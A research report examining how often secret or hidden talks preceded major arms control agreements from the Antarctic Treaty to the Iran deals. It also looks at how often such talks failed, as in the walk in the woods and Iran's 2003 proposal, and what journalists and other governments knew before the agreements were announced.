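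The twelve governments then held preparatory meetings in Washington for almost eighteen months. Beck's *Fifty years on* calls the meetings secret, and an essay by Paul Berkman in the same journal says there were sixty. The meetings were closed, but their existence was not hidden. When the formal conference opened in October 1959, Time's *The Antarctic Thaw over the Ice* reported that "secret preliminary meetings" had come first.

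Some governments also met separately. On 11 May 1959 the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, told an American official that their two countries should work out their disagreements before anyone announced the conference. The American agreed and arranged to see him the next morning, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959). A confidential cable in the National Archives of Australia (1959) describes a "meeting of the Six" that September, at which the Americans circulated a draft list of subjects for the conference. Such meetings probably settled a good deal, but *Cold Calculations* reports that the governments resolved one of the hardest issues, the ban on nuclear explosions, only at the conference.

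The Nonproliferation Treaty is the clearest case of two governments privately settling what a larger body was debating. The official talks took place in the eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, which the American and Soviet representatives co-chaired. The treaty was meant to stop nuclear powers from passing their weapons to other countries. An American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries was an obstacle, because the Soviets thought it would bring West Germany closer to the bomb. The two governments presented rival drafts in 1965. McDonnell (2023) recounts in *Working with the Adversary* that Secretary of State Dean Rusk suggested that October that they clear up the Soviet doubts about NATO in private, but the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wasn't persuaded.

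A year later Gromyko was more willing. Selezneva (2025), in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, describes how three American and three Soviet diplomats began drafting the central articles on the margins of the UN General Assembly in New York. By the end of September 1966 they had wording that would have stopped a nuclear power from transferring weapons to a country either individually or together with other members of an alliance. The wording was too broad for Washington, which kept nuclear weapons under American guard in allied countries and wanted to continue. A secret Soviet record, *Concerning Roshchin's Conversation with Foster on November 17, 1966* (University of Maryland Digital Archive, 1966), shows that the chief American negotiator, William Foster, was still objecting to the phrase about alliances seven weeks later.

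The two sides finally agreed to ban transfers "to any recipient whatsoever" and not to mention the weapons already in Europe. Selezneva calls the result an agreement to disagree. McDonnell considers this compromise the foundation of the treaty, and notes that the first article hardly changed between the end of 1966 and the signing in 1968.

On 24 August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union gave the other members of the Geneva committee identical drafts of the treaty. The article on inspections was still blank, and the co-chairmen kept negotiating it between themselves. The Soviet co-chairman offered his American counterpart a compromise on 1 September, according to a secret history that the U.S. State Department released in 2018. Reporters knew that Rusk and Gromyko were discussing the treaty in New York, but it is less clear what reporters knew about the six drafters, so classifying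 this case as one with hidden talks is doubtful.

Washington and Moscow used the same method for the Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor, and then for the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the U.S. State Department's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. They also settled the last disputes over the Outer Space Treaty in private consultations at the United Nations in late 1966, according to the department's narrative of that treaty. Those disputes were mostly about access to bases and tracking stations rather than the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, so it is doubtful that the consultations settled a central issue.

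### Biological and chemical weapons

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in July 1969. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons in the same treaty, and this disagreement blocked progress until 30 March 1971, when the Soviets accepted a ban on biological weapons alone. The American and Soviet co-chairmen, ambassadors James Leonard and Aleksei Roshchin, then worked out a text. Time described them leaving a conference room in Geneva visibly delighted. On 5 August they submitted separate but identical drafts, according to the UN disarmament office, UNODA.

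The Americans and Soviets changed the treaty considerably when they drafted it in private. The British draft had banned research on biological weapons and allowed inspectors to visit suspicious sites. According to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, the American and Soviet text left out both provisions. Other countries could still object, but the two most powerful members had already agreed on the text. No one has shown that hidden talks caused the Soviet Union to change its position in March, although Soviet files might explain the change better than the public statements do.

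Scientists had been discussing biological weapons for more than a decade by then. Pugwash devoted most of its 1959 conference to them (Pugwash, 2025). During another Pugwash conference in 1963, several biologists talked informally on a beach in Dubrovnik and proposed that a few European countries try out laboratory inspections. The following year Pugwash set up a study group, which met seven times by 1969 and involved 64 people from 16 countries.

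The chemist Julian Perry Robinson took part in much of this work and later wrote its history. In *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime against chemical and biological weapons*, Perry Robinson (1998) reports that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson introduced Henry Kissinger to serious thinking about biological arms control at a Pugwash meeting in 1967. Two years later, President Nixon, whose national security adviser was now Kissinger, renounced biological weapons. Perry Robinson wonders whether the Biological Weapons Convention would have come about without such contacts.

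That is possible, but the scientists' institutions did not get the treaty they had recommended. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which had taken over the trial inspections, publicly opposed separating biological from chemical weapons. Governments separated them anyway and left out the inspections that the trials had been testing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the same Geneva body finished in 1992, does have strict inspections. Unofficial work came closer to the final treaty in this case. Between 1974 and 1992, Pugwash held 25 meetings on chemical weapons, with 312 people from 38 countries. Its members organised trial visits to chemical plants in West Germany, the United States, Sweden, Switzerland and East Germany. National negotiators later ran their own trials, and by the end negotiators outnumbered the traditional participants at the Pugwash study group's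 workshops.

The official talks were public knowledge throughout. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) mentions that the chairman held private consultations between sessions. On 22 June 1992 his successor, Adolf von Wagner of Germany, proposed a complete text with his own compromises on the disputed issues. The United States accepted it a month later, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Australia had already published its own compromise draft in March, so it is hard to say how much the private consultations settled and how much the published drafts did.

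The Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons. Twenty-three countries began negotiating it openly in Vienna in March 1989. Jane Sharp's *Striving for Military Stability in Europe* (2006) covers both the Vienna sessions and the bargaining between governments. Secretary of State James Baker and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, resolved most of the remaining issues in New York in October 1990. Everyone knew the two ministers were meeting, and the delegations in Vienna had already negotiated much of the treaty, so this code is doubtful too.

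### Washington and Moscow after SALT I

Much of SALT II was settled in private at a publicly announced meeting. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, prepared the ground in Moscow in October 1974. A month later President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side. The Soviets also stopped insisting that American weapons based in Western Europe count towards the American total, according to the U.S. State Department's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985). The treaty still took until June 1979, largely because the two governments could not agree on whether to count a Soviet bomber and American cruise missiles. Kissinger and Dobrynin had kept up their private channel, but by 1974 Kissinger's control of the negotiations was no longer much of a secret. SALT II is therefore coded as a doubtful "no" for hidden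 talks.

The INF Treaty eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both governments' transcripts show that at Reykjavik in October 1986, President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in principle to keep none of the longer-range ones in Europe and only 100 warheads each on those elsewhere. Gorbachev then made this conditional on limits on American missile defence research, and the summit ended without a deal. He publicly dropped the condition in February 1987, and the leaders signed the treaty that December. Whether hidden talks preceded the treaty is coded as doubtful because two negotiators secretly worked out a formula in 1982, but both governments rejected it.

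START I, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years of publicly known negotiations. Its main private breakthrough came in September 1989, when Shevardnadze visited Baker in Wyoming with a letter from Gorbachev, and the Soviets stopped insisting on an agreement on missile defence first. Michael Beschloss and Strobe Talbott describe the meeting in *At the Highest Levels* (1993), along with the last dispute, over what would count as a new type of missile. The two presidents' teams resolved that dispute only two weeks before the signing in July 1991.

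Bush did not bargain with Moscow before announcing in September 1991 that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. A small group in Washington had worked out the plan in about three weeks, according to Susan Koch, a former Pentagon official, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (2012). Bush telephoned Gorbachev shortly before he spoke, and Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October. It was possible to act so fast because nobody verified the cuts.

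New START, signed in 2010, set lower limits on long-range weapons. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev announced the negotiation in April 2009, a year before they signed the treaty. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American delegation, recalls in *Negotiating the New START Treaty* (2021) that the talks in Geneva were confidential and that more senior officials stepped in when they stalled. The American national security adviser and top military officer flew to Moscow in January 2010 to discuss inspections and missile test data. The two presidents then settled a dispute about missile defence by telephone.

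### Two agreements reached mostly in the open

North Korea and the United States began formal talks in June 1993, after North Korea threatened to leave the Nonproliferation Treaty. They came close to war a year later. Former president Jimmy Carter then travelled to Pyongyang as a private citizen, though with the White House's knowledge, and Kim Il Sung told him North Korea would freeze its nuclear programme. Carter announced this on CNN before the administration had decided how to respond. The official talks resumed and produced the Agreed Framework in October 1994, under which North Korea was to freeze its reactors and receive two new ones less suited to making bombs.

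Carter's meeting with Kim settled a central issue. But a television crew was nearby, so the meeting was hardly secret, and its code depends on whether a well-publicised visit can include a private exchange. *Going Critical* (2004), by Robert Gallucci, who led the American negotiators, and two former colleagues, gives the official side. The American journalist and scholar Selig Harrison had also discussed a freeze with Kim a few days before Carter, which is why the table has a doubtful yes under Track II.

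The Mine Ban Treaty is the most open case on the list. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, publicly invited other governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. The announcement surprised many of the diplomats present, so even this process began with some quiet planning. After that, governments circulated drafts, campaigners sat in on the final negotiation in Oslo, and the American request for exceptions failed publicly. *To Walk Without Fear* (1998), a collection edited by Maxwell Cameron, Robert Lawson and Brian Tomlin, is an insider account of the process. The treaty meets the inclusion rule because Britain and France joined it. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, so it is weak evidence of what those three would do about weapons they value more.

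### Doubts about the other codes

The coding for SALT I is based on Kissinger's and Dobrynin's records, for Libya on Tobey's interviews, and for Iran on Burns's account. The coding for the 1963 test ban depends on whether confidential letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev count as secret talks. The letters about inspections stayed secret for only a few weeks, and the treaty did not require inspections.

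Unofficial (Track II) talks are easy to find before agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, because Pugwash and the Dartmouth Conference met for decades. Former American officials also met Iranian diplomats and scholars, starting in 2002. Evidence of such talks is weaker for the reciprocal cuts of 1991. In 1989, the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences measured the radiation from a nuclear cruise missile aboard a Soviet warship to show that inspectors could find such weapons, but this was only one of the kinds of weapon that Bush and Gorbachev withdrew.

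Whether the Mine Ban Treaty counts depends on how unofficial talks are defined. The Red Cross brought military officers and other experts together to discuss mines in 1993, but most of the unofficial work was public campaigning, not dialogue between experts from rival countries. Before the Antarctic Treaty, scientists from both blocs had worked together on the continent during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, but they were studying ice and weather, not discussing how to keep weapons out.

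### Why the count could be wrong

A "no" under hidden talks means only that nobody has disclosed any. American law requires the State Department to publish its main diplomatic records within 30 years, but the volume covering the Kissinger-Dobrynin channel from October 1970 to October 1971 appeared in September 2011, 40 years later. The declassification review alone took five years, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface*.

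Even officials can go a long time without knowing what happened in secret talks. When the State Department's historians wrote their classified study of the summits in 1985, they were still asking the White House for its records and could say only that Kissinger had left submarines out of the 1971 understanding "for reasons which are unclear". Other information comes out by accident. *Preparatory meetings for the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59*, an article from 1985 that went online in 2009, draws on an American admiral's private papers for new information about the first 26 meetings.

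The recent cases are the least certain. If the State Department keeps to its deadline, it will publish the main records on New START by about 2040 and those on the Iran deals by about 2045. Researchers may learn less, or nothing, from Russian and Chinese archives. Track II talks are also hard to document, because Pugwash forbids participants to disclose who said what. Perry Robinson points out that even after several decades, Pugwash had not found a way to release them from this obligation.

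Still, the most important secret talks are probably already known. People who achieve a breakthrough in secret usually want credit for it. Kissinger described his channel at length in memoirs that began to appear in 1979, the American and British governments announced their success with Libya themselves, and reporters revealed the Iranian channel within hours of the interim deal. Contacts that achieved little, or that would embarrass someone, are more likely to stay secret. Opening the archives would therefore probably add some minor cases to the count, and perhaps one or two major ones.

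The selection of cases pushes the count the other way. Someone who starts with the best-known stories will think of Kissinger and Dobrynin, the spies who went to Libya and the meetings in Oman, and will find hidden talks in all three. Researchers can also have good reasons to select cases in a way that would bias a count. McDonnell listed every significant American attempt at nuclear cooperation with a rival great power, including the failures, and then chose three that were well documented. That makes sense for studying how cooperation works, but in a count it would favour negotiations that left a good story or extensive records.

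The list of eighteen probably has this problem too, because agreements with dramatic histories are more likely to be judged major. Adding the seven agreements excluded only because they were not judged major would bring in the Cuban settlement, which included a secret promise about missiles in Turkey, and six that are not known for hidden talks. If those six really had none, the share would be 4 of 25, or 16 percent, almost the same as for the eighteen.

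The count of private exchanges is more likely to be too high. Negotiators talk in corridors, over dinner and on aeroplanes, and a historian with enough documents can nearly always find a conversation that seems decisive. "Central issue" can also be interpreted broadly. A stricter reader could reasonably reject all five doubtful yeses in that column, which would leave nine agreements, or ten if Libya's hidden talks are counted.

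Hidden talks probably preceded four or five of the eighteen agreements. Three cases are certain, and it would be surprising if closed archives held no others. Reaching eight would require counting early soundings, leaders' letters and a rejected formula as hidden talks, though none of these did what the channels to Moscow, Tripoli and Tehran did.

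## How often did secret talks fail?

Secret talks came before at least three of the eighteen landmark agreements, but forecasters can't infer from this how likely such talks are to succeed, because a list of agreements leaves out talks that ended without one. Assuming three secret talks succeeded, the success rate would be one half if three others failed, but only one in ten if 27 others failed.

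Failed talks are also more likely to stay secret. When they do come out, it is often because someone wants to blame someone else, as happened with a 1982 compromise on missiles in Europe and a 2003 proposal from Iran.

### The walk in the woods

In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe by 1983 unless negotiations first dealt with the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. In ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), a selection of diplomats' oral histories, the American delegate Thomas Graham recalls that the United States planned to send 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles. Talks opened in Geneva in November 1981. President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviets scrapped all their missiles of this kind, an offer that became known as the zero option. The Soviets refused and insisted on counting British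 and French nuclear weapons on the American side.

Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, thought the Soviets would not concede much unless the Americans did too. In mid-July 1982 he went for a walk in the hills near Geneva with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky. According to James Graham Wilson's biography, *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze brought four papers, which the two men went through together. The first made the case for a complete package, and the last listed fifteen elements of a possible compromise. Reagan had authorised Nitze to explore "any possibility of significant movement", but Nitze had not cleared the papers with the White House or the State Department.

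Strobe Talbott gave the main numbers in *Deadly Gambits* (1984). Each country could have 75 missile launchers in Europe. An American launcher held four single-warhead cruise missiles and an SS-20 carried three warheads, so the Americans would have had 300 warheads and the Soviets 225. The Soviets could keep another 90 SS-20s in Asia, and British and French weapons would not count. The Soviets had about 200 SS-20s west of the Urals at the time, so they would have had to remove most of them.

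In return, the United States would give up the Pershing II. The Soviets feared it more than the cruise missiles because it was fast and accurate enough to destroy their command posts with little warning.

In Graham's account, the American military chiefs favoured the plan at first and Reagan viewed it favourably. But Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who had devised the zero option, had been out of town. When he learned of the plan, he got Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger to ask for another meeting, at which Weinberger attacked it. Reagan then rejected the plan and told Nitze to inform the Soviets that the president was "one tough son of a bitch". Richard Boverie, who handled arms control on the White House staff, had warned in July that Nitze had gone "far beyond his instructions". Boverie thought that by discussing a number other than zero, Nitze might have shown Moscow that the zero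 option was negotiable.

The State Department had different objections. Peter Swiers, who worked on the issue there, told ADST's interviewer that nobody could reliably count mobile missiles, but a single sighting would prove a violation of a total ban. European governments had also committed to the zero option at American insistence. Swiers didn't want to desert them the way he felt President Carter had deserted West Germany in the 1970s, when Carter persuaded it to back a new nuclear weapon and then dropped the idea.

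Moscow rejected the plan too, according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*. Edward Rowny, who led the American side in the parallel talks on long-range weapons, says in the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviets rejected it before Washington did. If he is right, Perle's intervention didn't decide the outcome. But Rowny disliked the plan and was relieved when it failed, so he isn't a neutral witness. The Soviet reasons are less well documented than the American ones, but the plan would have required Moscow to stop counting British and French weapons.

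The plan stayed secret for six months. The *New York Times* described it on 16 January 1983, soon after the White House dismissed Eugene Rostow, the arms control director, who had supported Nitze. In November, Soviet ambassadors told European governments that Nitze had made another private offer, to cancel the whole NATO deployment if the Soviets cut their SS-20s in Europe to 120. *Time* reported that the Soviets had made the offer and that Nitze had instructions to turn it down. The privacy that would have let Nitze disown a conversation also meant that the Soviets could misreport it.

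American missiles began to arrive that autumn, and the Soviets walked out of the talks. The 1987 treaty was much closer to Reagan's zero option than to the walk-in-the-woods formula. It eliminated 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, including the Pershing IIs and the SS-20s in Asia, and allowed inspectors to visit missile sites.

Rowny argues that Nitze's compromise would have prevented this better treaty. He may be right, since the Pershing II gave Moscow a strong reason to accept a limit of zero. But the treaty also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, whose rise to power nobody could count on in 1982. The compromise would also have limited the missiles five years earlier. So the failure of the walk in the woods wasn't clearly a loss for arms control.

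### Iran's proposal of 2003

In May 2003, a few weeks after the United States invaded Iraq, the Swiss ambassador in Tehran, Tim Guldimann, sent Washington what he said was an Iranian proposal. Switzerland represented American interests in Iran. Washington never replied to the proposal, which covered Iran's nuclear programme, its support for armed groups such as Hezbollah and Hamas, and its hostility to Israel. In return, Iran wanted security guarantees, an end to sanctions and a promise that the United States would not try to overthrow its government.

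Officials and experts who spoke to Frontline for *The "Grand Bargain" Fax* in 2007 disagreed about almost everything else. Flynt Leverett, who had handled the Middle East on the National Security Council staff, said Guldimann's cover letter described the proposal as fully authorised, including by the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Leverett compared the proposal to the messages through Pakistan that prepared President Nixon's opening to China. Gary Sick, a former White House aide, said the people who drafted the proposal told him they had revised it twice and shown it to all of Iran's key leaders.

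Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, couldn't tell which parts of the message came from the Iranians and which from the Swiss. He thought Guldimann was so keen to improve relations that he might have added to it. The proposal also didn't match what Iranian intelligence officials were telling Americans face to face. Hossein Shariatmadari, editor of the hardline newspaper *Kayhan*, was certain that Khamenei had not approved it and suspected that Guldimann had written it himself. Mohammad Ali Abtahi, an Iranian vice president at the time, said only that it was unclear whether all levels of the leadership had agreed.

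Most accounts say Sadegh Kharazi, Iran's ambassador to France, wrote the proposal, according to Arms Control Wonk (2006). Patrick Clawson of the Washington Institute told Frontline that its author had lost a post as deputy foreign minister over unauthorised contacts with Americans, so Iran could easily have disowned him. Clawson argued that governments in the Middle East make serious offers through their intelligence services. Iran was already talking to the American diplomat Zalmay Khalilzad and could have given him the proposal.

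Clawson's argument about intelligence services fits Libya, which approached MI6 that same spring, but not Iran's later behaviour. The channel that led to the 2013 deal began with an unsigned note and a message carried by a tanker executive, so an unlikely messenger is weak evidence that an offer is false. The scholar Vali Nasr gave Frontline another reason for an indirect approach. President Bush had named Iran as part of an "axis of evil" after it helped the Americans in Afghanistan, so Iranian reformists were taking a risk by trying again.

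Even a fully authorised offer might have failed. John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, told Secretary of State Colin Powell it was a bad idea. Lawrence Wilkerson, Powell's former chief of staff, said Vice President Dick Cheney had rejected it. But when Wilkerson said so publicly, Powell wrote to him that he, Powell, had also opposed engaging Iran, according to The Forward's *Book Reveals Details of Iran’s Diplomatic Outreach to Israel*.

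The proposal probably came from Iranian diplomats with some support above them, but there isn't enough evidence to treat it as Khamenei's offer. That makes it hard to decide whether to count it as a failure. It was a secret approach that failed if Iran's leaders had approved it, but if they hadn't, there was no government offer to reject. Even a real approach that gets no reply isn't quite the same as a negotiation that breaks down.

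### Talks that everyone knew about

In 2025, Oman hosted talks between the United States and Iran, as it had in secret before the 2013 deal. This time the public knew about the talks, their subject, and the names of the negotiators, but not what the two sides were offering each other. *Iran and US agree to more talks over Tehran’s nuclear program* (Gambrell, 2025) describes reporters watching a convoy drive through Muscat on 12 April while an Iranian spokesman announced on social media that talks had begun. The governments disagreed publicly about whether the talks were direct. After several more rounds, Israel attacked Iran in June, starting a 12-day war in which the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

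The next attempt was just as public. On 6 February 2026 the American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner held indirect talks in Muscat with Abbas Araghchi, who had taken part in the secret meetings of 2013 and was now Iran's foreign minister. The admiral in charge of American forces in the Middle East attended in dress uniform. Michigan Public's *U.S. holds indirect talks with Iran, with a U.S. military commander present* (2026) reported that it remained unclear what terms Iran would discuss. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the United States and Iran were working on a 14-point memorandum to end the war, with the main nuclear questions left for later negotiations.

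The comparison with 2025 doesn't show that secrecy made the difference in 2013, because too much else had changed. Before the 2013 deal, American negotiators were willing to consider a small enrichment programme, whereas Witkoff's opening position in 2025 was that Iran should dismantle its programme. By then Iran had also enriched uranium almost to weapons grade and had seen the United States leave the previous deal. Secrecy clearly does affect the record of failures. Anyone counting closed talks can include the rounds of 2025 and 2026, but a hidden round that ended in the same way might have left no trace.

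### What datasets on war can add

Researchers have compiled more complete records of negotiations during wars. For *Words of War*, the political scientist Eric Min used more than 350 sources to identify the days on which enemies negotiated in 92 wars between countries from 1823 to 2003. He found 189 periods of negotiation, of which 49, or 26 percent, ended the war. The share was 34 percent when the warring governments sought the talks themselves and 14 percent when outsiders pressed them to talk.

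These rates depend on whether we count attempts or wars. In the Korean War, two periods of negotiation broke down before a third produced the armistice. That is one success in three if we count attempts, or one in one if we count wars. Because a war can end only once, Min's 49 successes mean that negotiation ended 49 wars, or 53 percent of the total, about twice the success rate per attempt.

Min's overall figures combine secret and open talks, and probably omit recent secret ones. The latest secret talks in his data took place in 1965, between a former American ambassador and a North Vietnamese representative, and Min warns that later talks may still be classified.

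*Peace Negotiations in Civil Conflicts* (Arı 2022) leaves secret talks out of its data on civil wars. Whether anyone learns of such talks depends on journalists and on when secret services release their files, which varies too much between countries for a fair comparison. The data cover 1975 to 2013 and include 99 comprehensive peace agreements, but 18 of these later collapsed, so reaching an agreement is a generous definition of success.

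Kaya Uyar (2025), in *Exploring Covert Diplomacy in Peace Negotiations*, collected data on secret contacts between 56 randomly selected armed groups and the democratic governments they fought between 1970 and 2015. There were about 18 to 23 percent fewer terrorist attacks when senior officials took part in the contacts. The study doesn't report how often contacts led to a settlement, but its Colombian cases show how much this could vary. Between 1982 and June 2014, when it made the talks public, the government had 95 secret contacts with the ELN, a rebel group, without reaching a peace agreement. With the FARC, another rebel group, six months of secret contacts in 2012 led to open negotiations and a final agreement in 2016.

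*Talks before the talks* (Doyle and Hegele, 2021) comes closest to testing whether early contacts help. It covered nearly all civil conflicts from 2005 to 2015 and found little evidence that efforts to bring enemies together before formal negotiations made a peace agreement more likely. Kaya Uyar objects that the study relied on a yearbook that doesn't disclose its sources and ignored secret talks held alongside formal ones. Even if the finding is right, such contacts could have come before many agreements without making them more likely.

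None of these datasets covers arms control. Governments at war lose people every day, which gives them a reason to settle that rivals in peacetime don't have. A ceasefire can also begin before the two sides agree on technical questions that an arms control agreement has to settle, such as how to count missiles. But talking at all is a bigger step for a government that refuses to recognise the rebels it is fighting. It isn't clear whether these differences make arms talks more or less likely to succeed overall. Kaya Uyar also excluded preparatory meetings attended only by intelligence officers, and such officers conducted most of the negotiations with Libya.

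### How wide is the range?

The arms cases give a rough range for the success rate, depending on which failures are counted. The talks before SALT I, Libya's disarmament and the Iran deal succeeded. Counting only the walk in the woods and Iran's 2003 proposal as failures gives three successes in five attempts, or 60 percent. A stricter count adds three failures: the earlier secret talks with Libya that began in 1999, the private letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev about a complete test ban, and Kennedy's attempt to enlist Khrushchev against China's nuclear programme. That gives three successes in eight attempts, or 38 percent. If two more failures stayed secret for each of the five known ones, the rate falls to three in eighteen, or 17 percent.

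A reasonable range for the success rate of secret arms talks is therefore about 15 to 60 percent, as the evidence is too thin to support a single number. The true rate is more likely to be in the lower half of this range, because governments can keep failures secret more easily than successes. Min's wartime rates fall in or very near the range, but they don't confirm it because they measure something different.

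## What could outsiders see before the agreements were announced?

Outsiders usually saw very little. Of five well-documented cases of hidden talks, journalists published a credible report of only one while the talks were going on. That was the channel between the United States and Iran, and the early reports were incomplete and partly wrong, and officials denied them. Some journalists and at least one foreign government knew more than they made public.

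The table gives the date of the first published report that talks existed, even if the report revealed nothing about their content. It excludes tips that journalists never published and what other governments learned through spying, because a forecaster could not have used either.

| Hidden talks | Opened | First credible published report | Official disclosure | Opening to report | Opening to disclosure |
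|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles, Cuban crisis | 27 October 1962 | 1969, in Robert Kennedy's memoir, which played the deal down | 1982, by six former officials | About 6 years | About 20 years |
| SALT | 9 January 1971 | None known before the announcement | 20 May 1971, without naming Kissinger or Dobrynin | None | 4 months |
| Walk in the woods | Mid-July 1982 | 16 January 1983 | None before the press report | 6 months | No earlier than the report |
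| Libya | March 2003 | None known before the announcement | 19 December 2003 | None | 9 months |
| Iran | 2011 or 2012 | 20 October 2012 | 24 November 2013 | Less than 2 years | Between 1 and 3 years |

For SALT, the table uses the date of Kissinger's offer on missiles as the opening date, because he and Dobrynin had been meeting privately since 1969. It omits the earlier talks with Libya because it is unclear what the press knew about them at the time, and Iran's 2003 proposal because it never led to talks. It also omits the letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev, which are a doubtful case.

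### Iran: a leak and two denials

The first serious report about Iran appeared in the *New York Times* on 20 October 2012, less than three weeks before the American presidential election. In *U.S. Officials Say Iran Has Agreed to Nuclear Talks*, Cooper and Landler (2012) cited Obama administration officials who said the United States and Iran had agreed in principle to negotiate one-on-one about Iran's nuclear programme. According to DW's summary of the report in *US and Iran deny talks* (2012), secret negotiations had led to this agreement. Iran wanted to wait until after the election to know whom it would be dealing with.

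The White House responded the same day. In *Statement by NSC Spokesman Tommy Vietor on Iran*, Vietor (2012) wrote that it was "not true" that the two countries had agreed to one-on-one talks "or any meeting after the American elections". He didn't deny that their officials had already been in contact, and he repeated that the United States was prepared to meet Iran bilaterally. Foreign Minister Salehi, who by his own later account had helped set up the secret channel, denied any talks at all. "We do not have anything such as talks with the United States," he told an Iranian news agency, as quoted in *Iran, U.S. Deny Report on Bilateral Talks* from USIP's Iran Primer.

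The *Times* was right that there were secret contacts, but may have been wrong that they had produced an agreement. American officials later told the Associated Press that even in March 2013 they only wanted to see whether bilateral talks could be arranged. If so, Vietor's denial was literally true. Salehi's later account supports the *Times* report of a pause for the American election, although he said the Americans had asked for it. Readers in 2012 didn't have these later accounts, and WBUR (2012) reported that several American officials didn't expect direct talks any time soon.

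On 5 November the Israeli newspaper *Yediot Ahronot* reported that senior Israeli officials knew of secret negotiations that had been under way for several months. It said Valerie Jarrett, an Iranian-born adviser to Obama, led the American side, according to The Algemeiner's *Obama Adviser Valerie Jarrett is Leading Secret Talks With Iran* (2012). The Forward's *Was Valerie Jarrett Obama’s Secret Iran Link?* adds that the newspaper named Salehi as her Iranian counterpart. The talks were real and Salehi was involved in them, but no good evidence has emerged that Jarrett was.

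A forecaster who followed the official statements that winter would probably have decided that both newspapers were wrong. On 6 February 2013, the Fox News reporter James Rosen asked the State Department whether the administration had held secret bilateral talks with Iran. The spokeswoman, Victoria Nuland, replied, "on a government-to-government level, no" (date from the Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Admits It Obeyed 'Deliberate Request' to Purge Video of Iran*; transcript in Mediaite's *State Department Appears to Edit Briefing Video to Remove Admission of Falsehood*). The next day, the Carnegie Endowment's news digest *Tough U.S. Sanctions on Iran Go Into Effect* (2013) carried a headline saying that Iran's supreme leader had rejected direct talks. Burns met the Iranians in Oman the following month.

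### What reporters and Israel knew about Iran

The Americans took care to hide the trip to Oman. Burns and his colleagues arrived on a military plane, and there was no reception for them, according to The New Daily. An introduction to a radio interview with Burns mentions unmarked government planes, back entrances and public schedules that left out where he really was.

Someone nevertheless tipped off the Associated Press shortly after the March meeting. The White House and the State Department disputed parts of the account, and the AP couldn't confirm that the meeting had taken place, so it didn't publish the story. In the autumn its reporters found further signs of secret diplomacy and questioned officials again. The officials confirmed the details only when the six-power talks in Geneva seemed about to succeed, eight months after the tip.

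The website Al-Monitor learned that Burns was in Geneva during the round of 7 to 9 November, despite the service lifts and the separate hotel. It then found out more about the secret channel, but agreed to hold the story when the administration asked.

Israel knew too, though its officials disagree about when they found out. Axios' *Netanyahu rejected an Omani proposal for Israel-Iran talks in 2013* (2020) puts the discovery in early 2013, while a senior official cited in Haaretz's *Israeli intel revealed secret U.S.-Iran talks, months before Obama briefed Netanyahu* (2013) put it near the beginning of the summer. Yaakov Amidror, Netanyahu's national security adviser, told Axios that he had complained to his American counterpart, Susan Rice, that it was insulting to think Israel wouldn't find out. Rice took that job only in July, so this complaint can't confirm the earlier date. A *Wall Street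 Journal* account summarised in The Times of Israel's *Israel breached Iran airspace in 2012* places such an exchange in September, on the day Obama telephoned Rouhani, when Amidror told Rice that Israel had identified unmarked American government planes in Muscat. American intelligence had been monitoring Israeli communications to make sure that Israel didn't know.

There is evidence that Israeli officials knew about the secret talks before they were disclosed. Haaretz reported that in the months before the disclosure, senior Israeli ministers had told journalists that the United States had a secret, direct channel to Iran and that the six-power talks were only a cover. The ministers gave no details of who was involved, and the White House repeatedly denied the claim. These statements are stronger evidence than what Israeli officials said after the disclosure, when they had a reason to exaggerate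 how early they knew to avoid admitting that an ally had fooled them.

On 7 November 2013, seventeen days before the official disclosure, the *Wall Street Journal* published the first accurate description of who was talking and where. *U.S.-Iran Thaw Grew From Years Of Behind-the-Scenes Talks* (Solomon and Lee, 2013) reported that Puneet Talwar of the White House had met Iranian officials in Muscat. It didn't mention Burns or Sullivan, who had led the higher-level talks, and it revealed little about what was discussed beyond Talwar's message that Washington wanted to settle the nuclear dispute peacefully. By then the secret meetings had produced much of the interim deal.

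### Less to see in 1971, 1982 and 2003

In early 1971 the public could follow the dispute over missiles but not the private talks about it. According to Garrity and Mahan, leaks and informed speculation soon put the basic disagreement in the press, including the divisions within the American government. Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely opponent of Nixon in the next election, claimed the SALT negotiations were going nowhere. Nixon told senior senators that progress was at least modestly encouraging and that the next few months would be critical. This was a real hint, but Nixon also wanted their votes for the Safeguard missile defences, so he had reason to sound hopeful even without progress.

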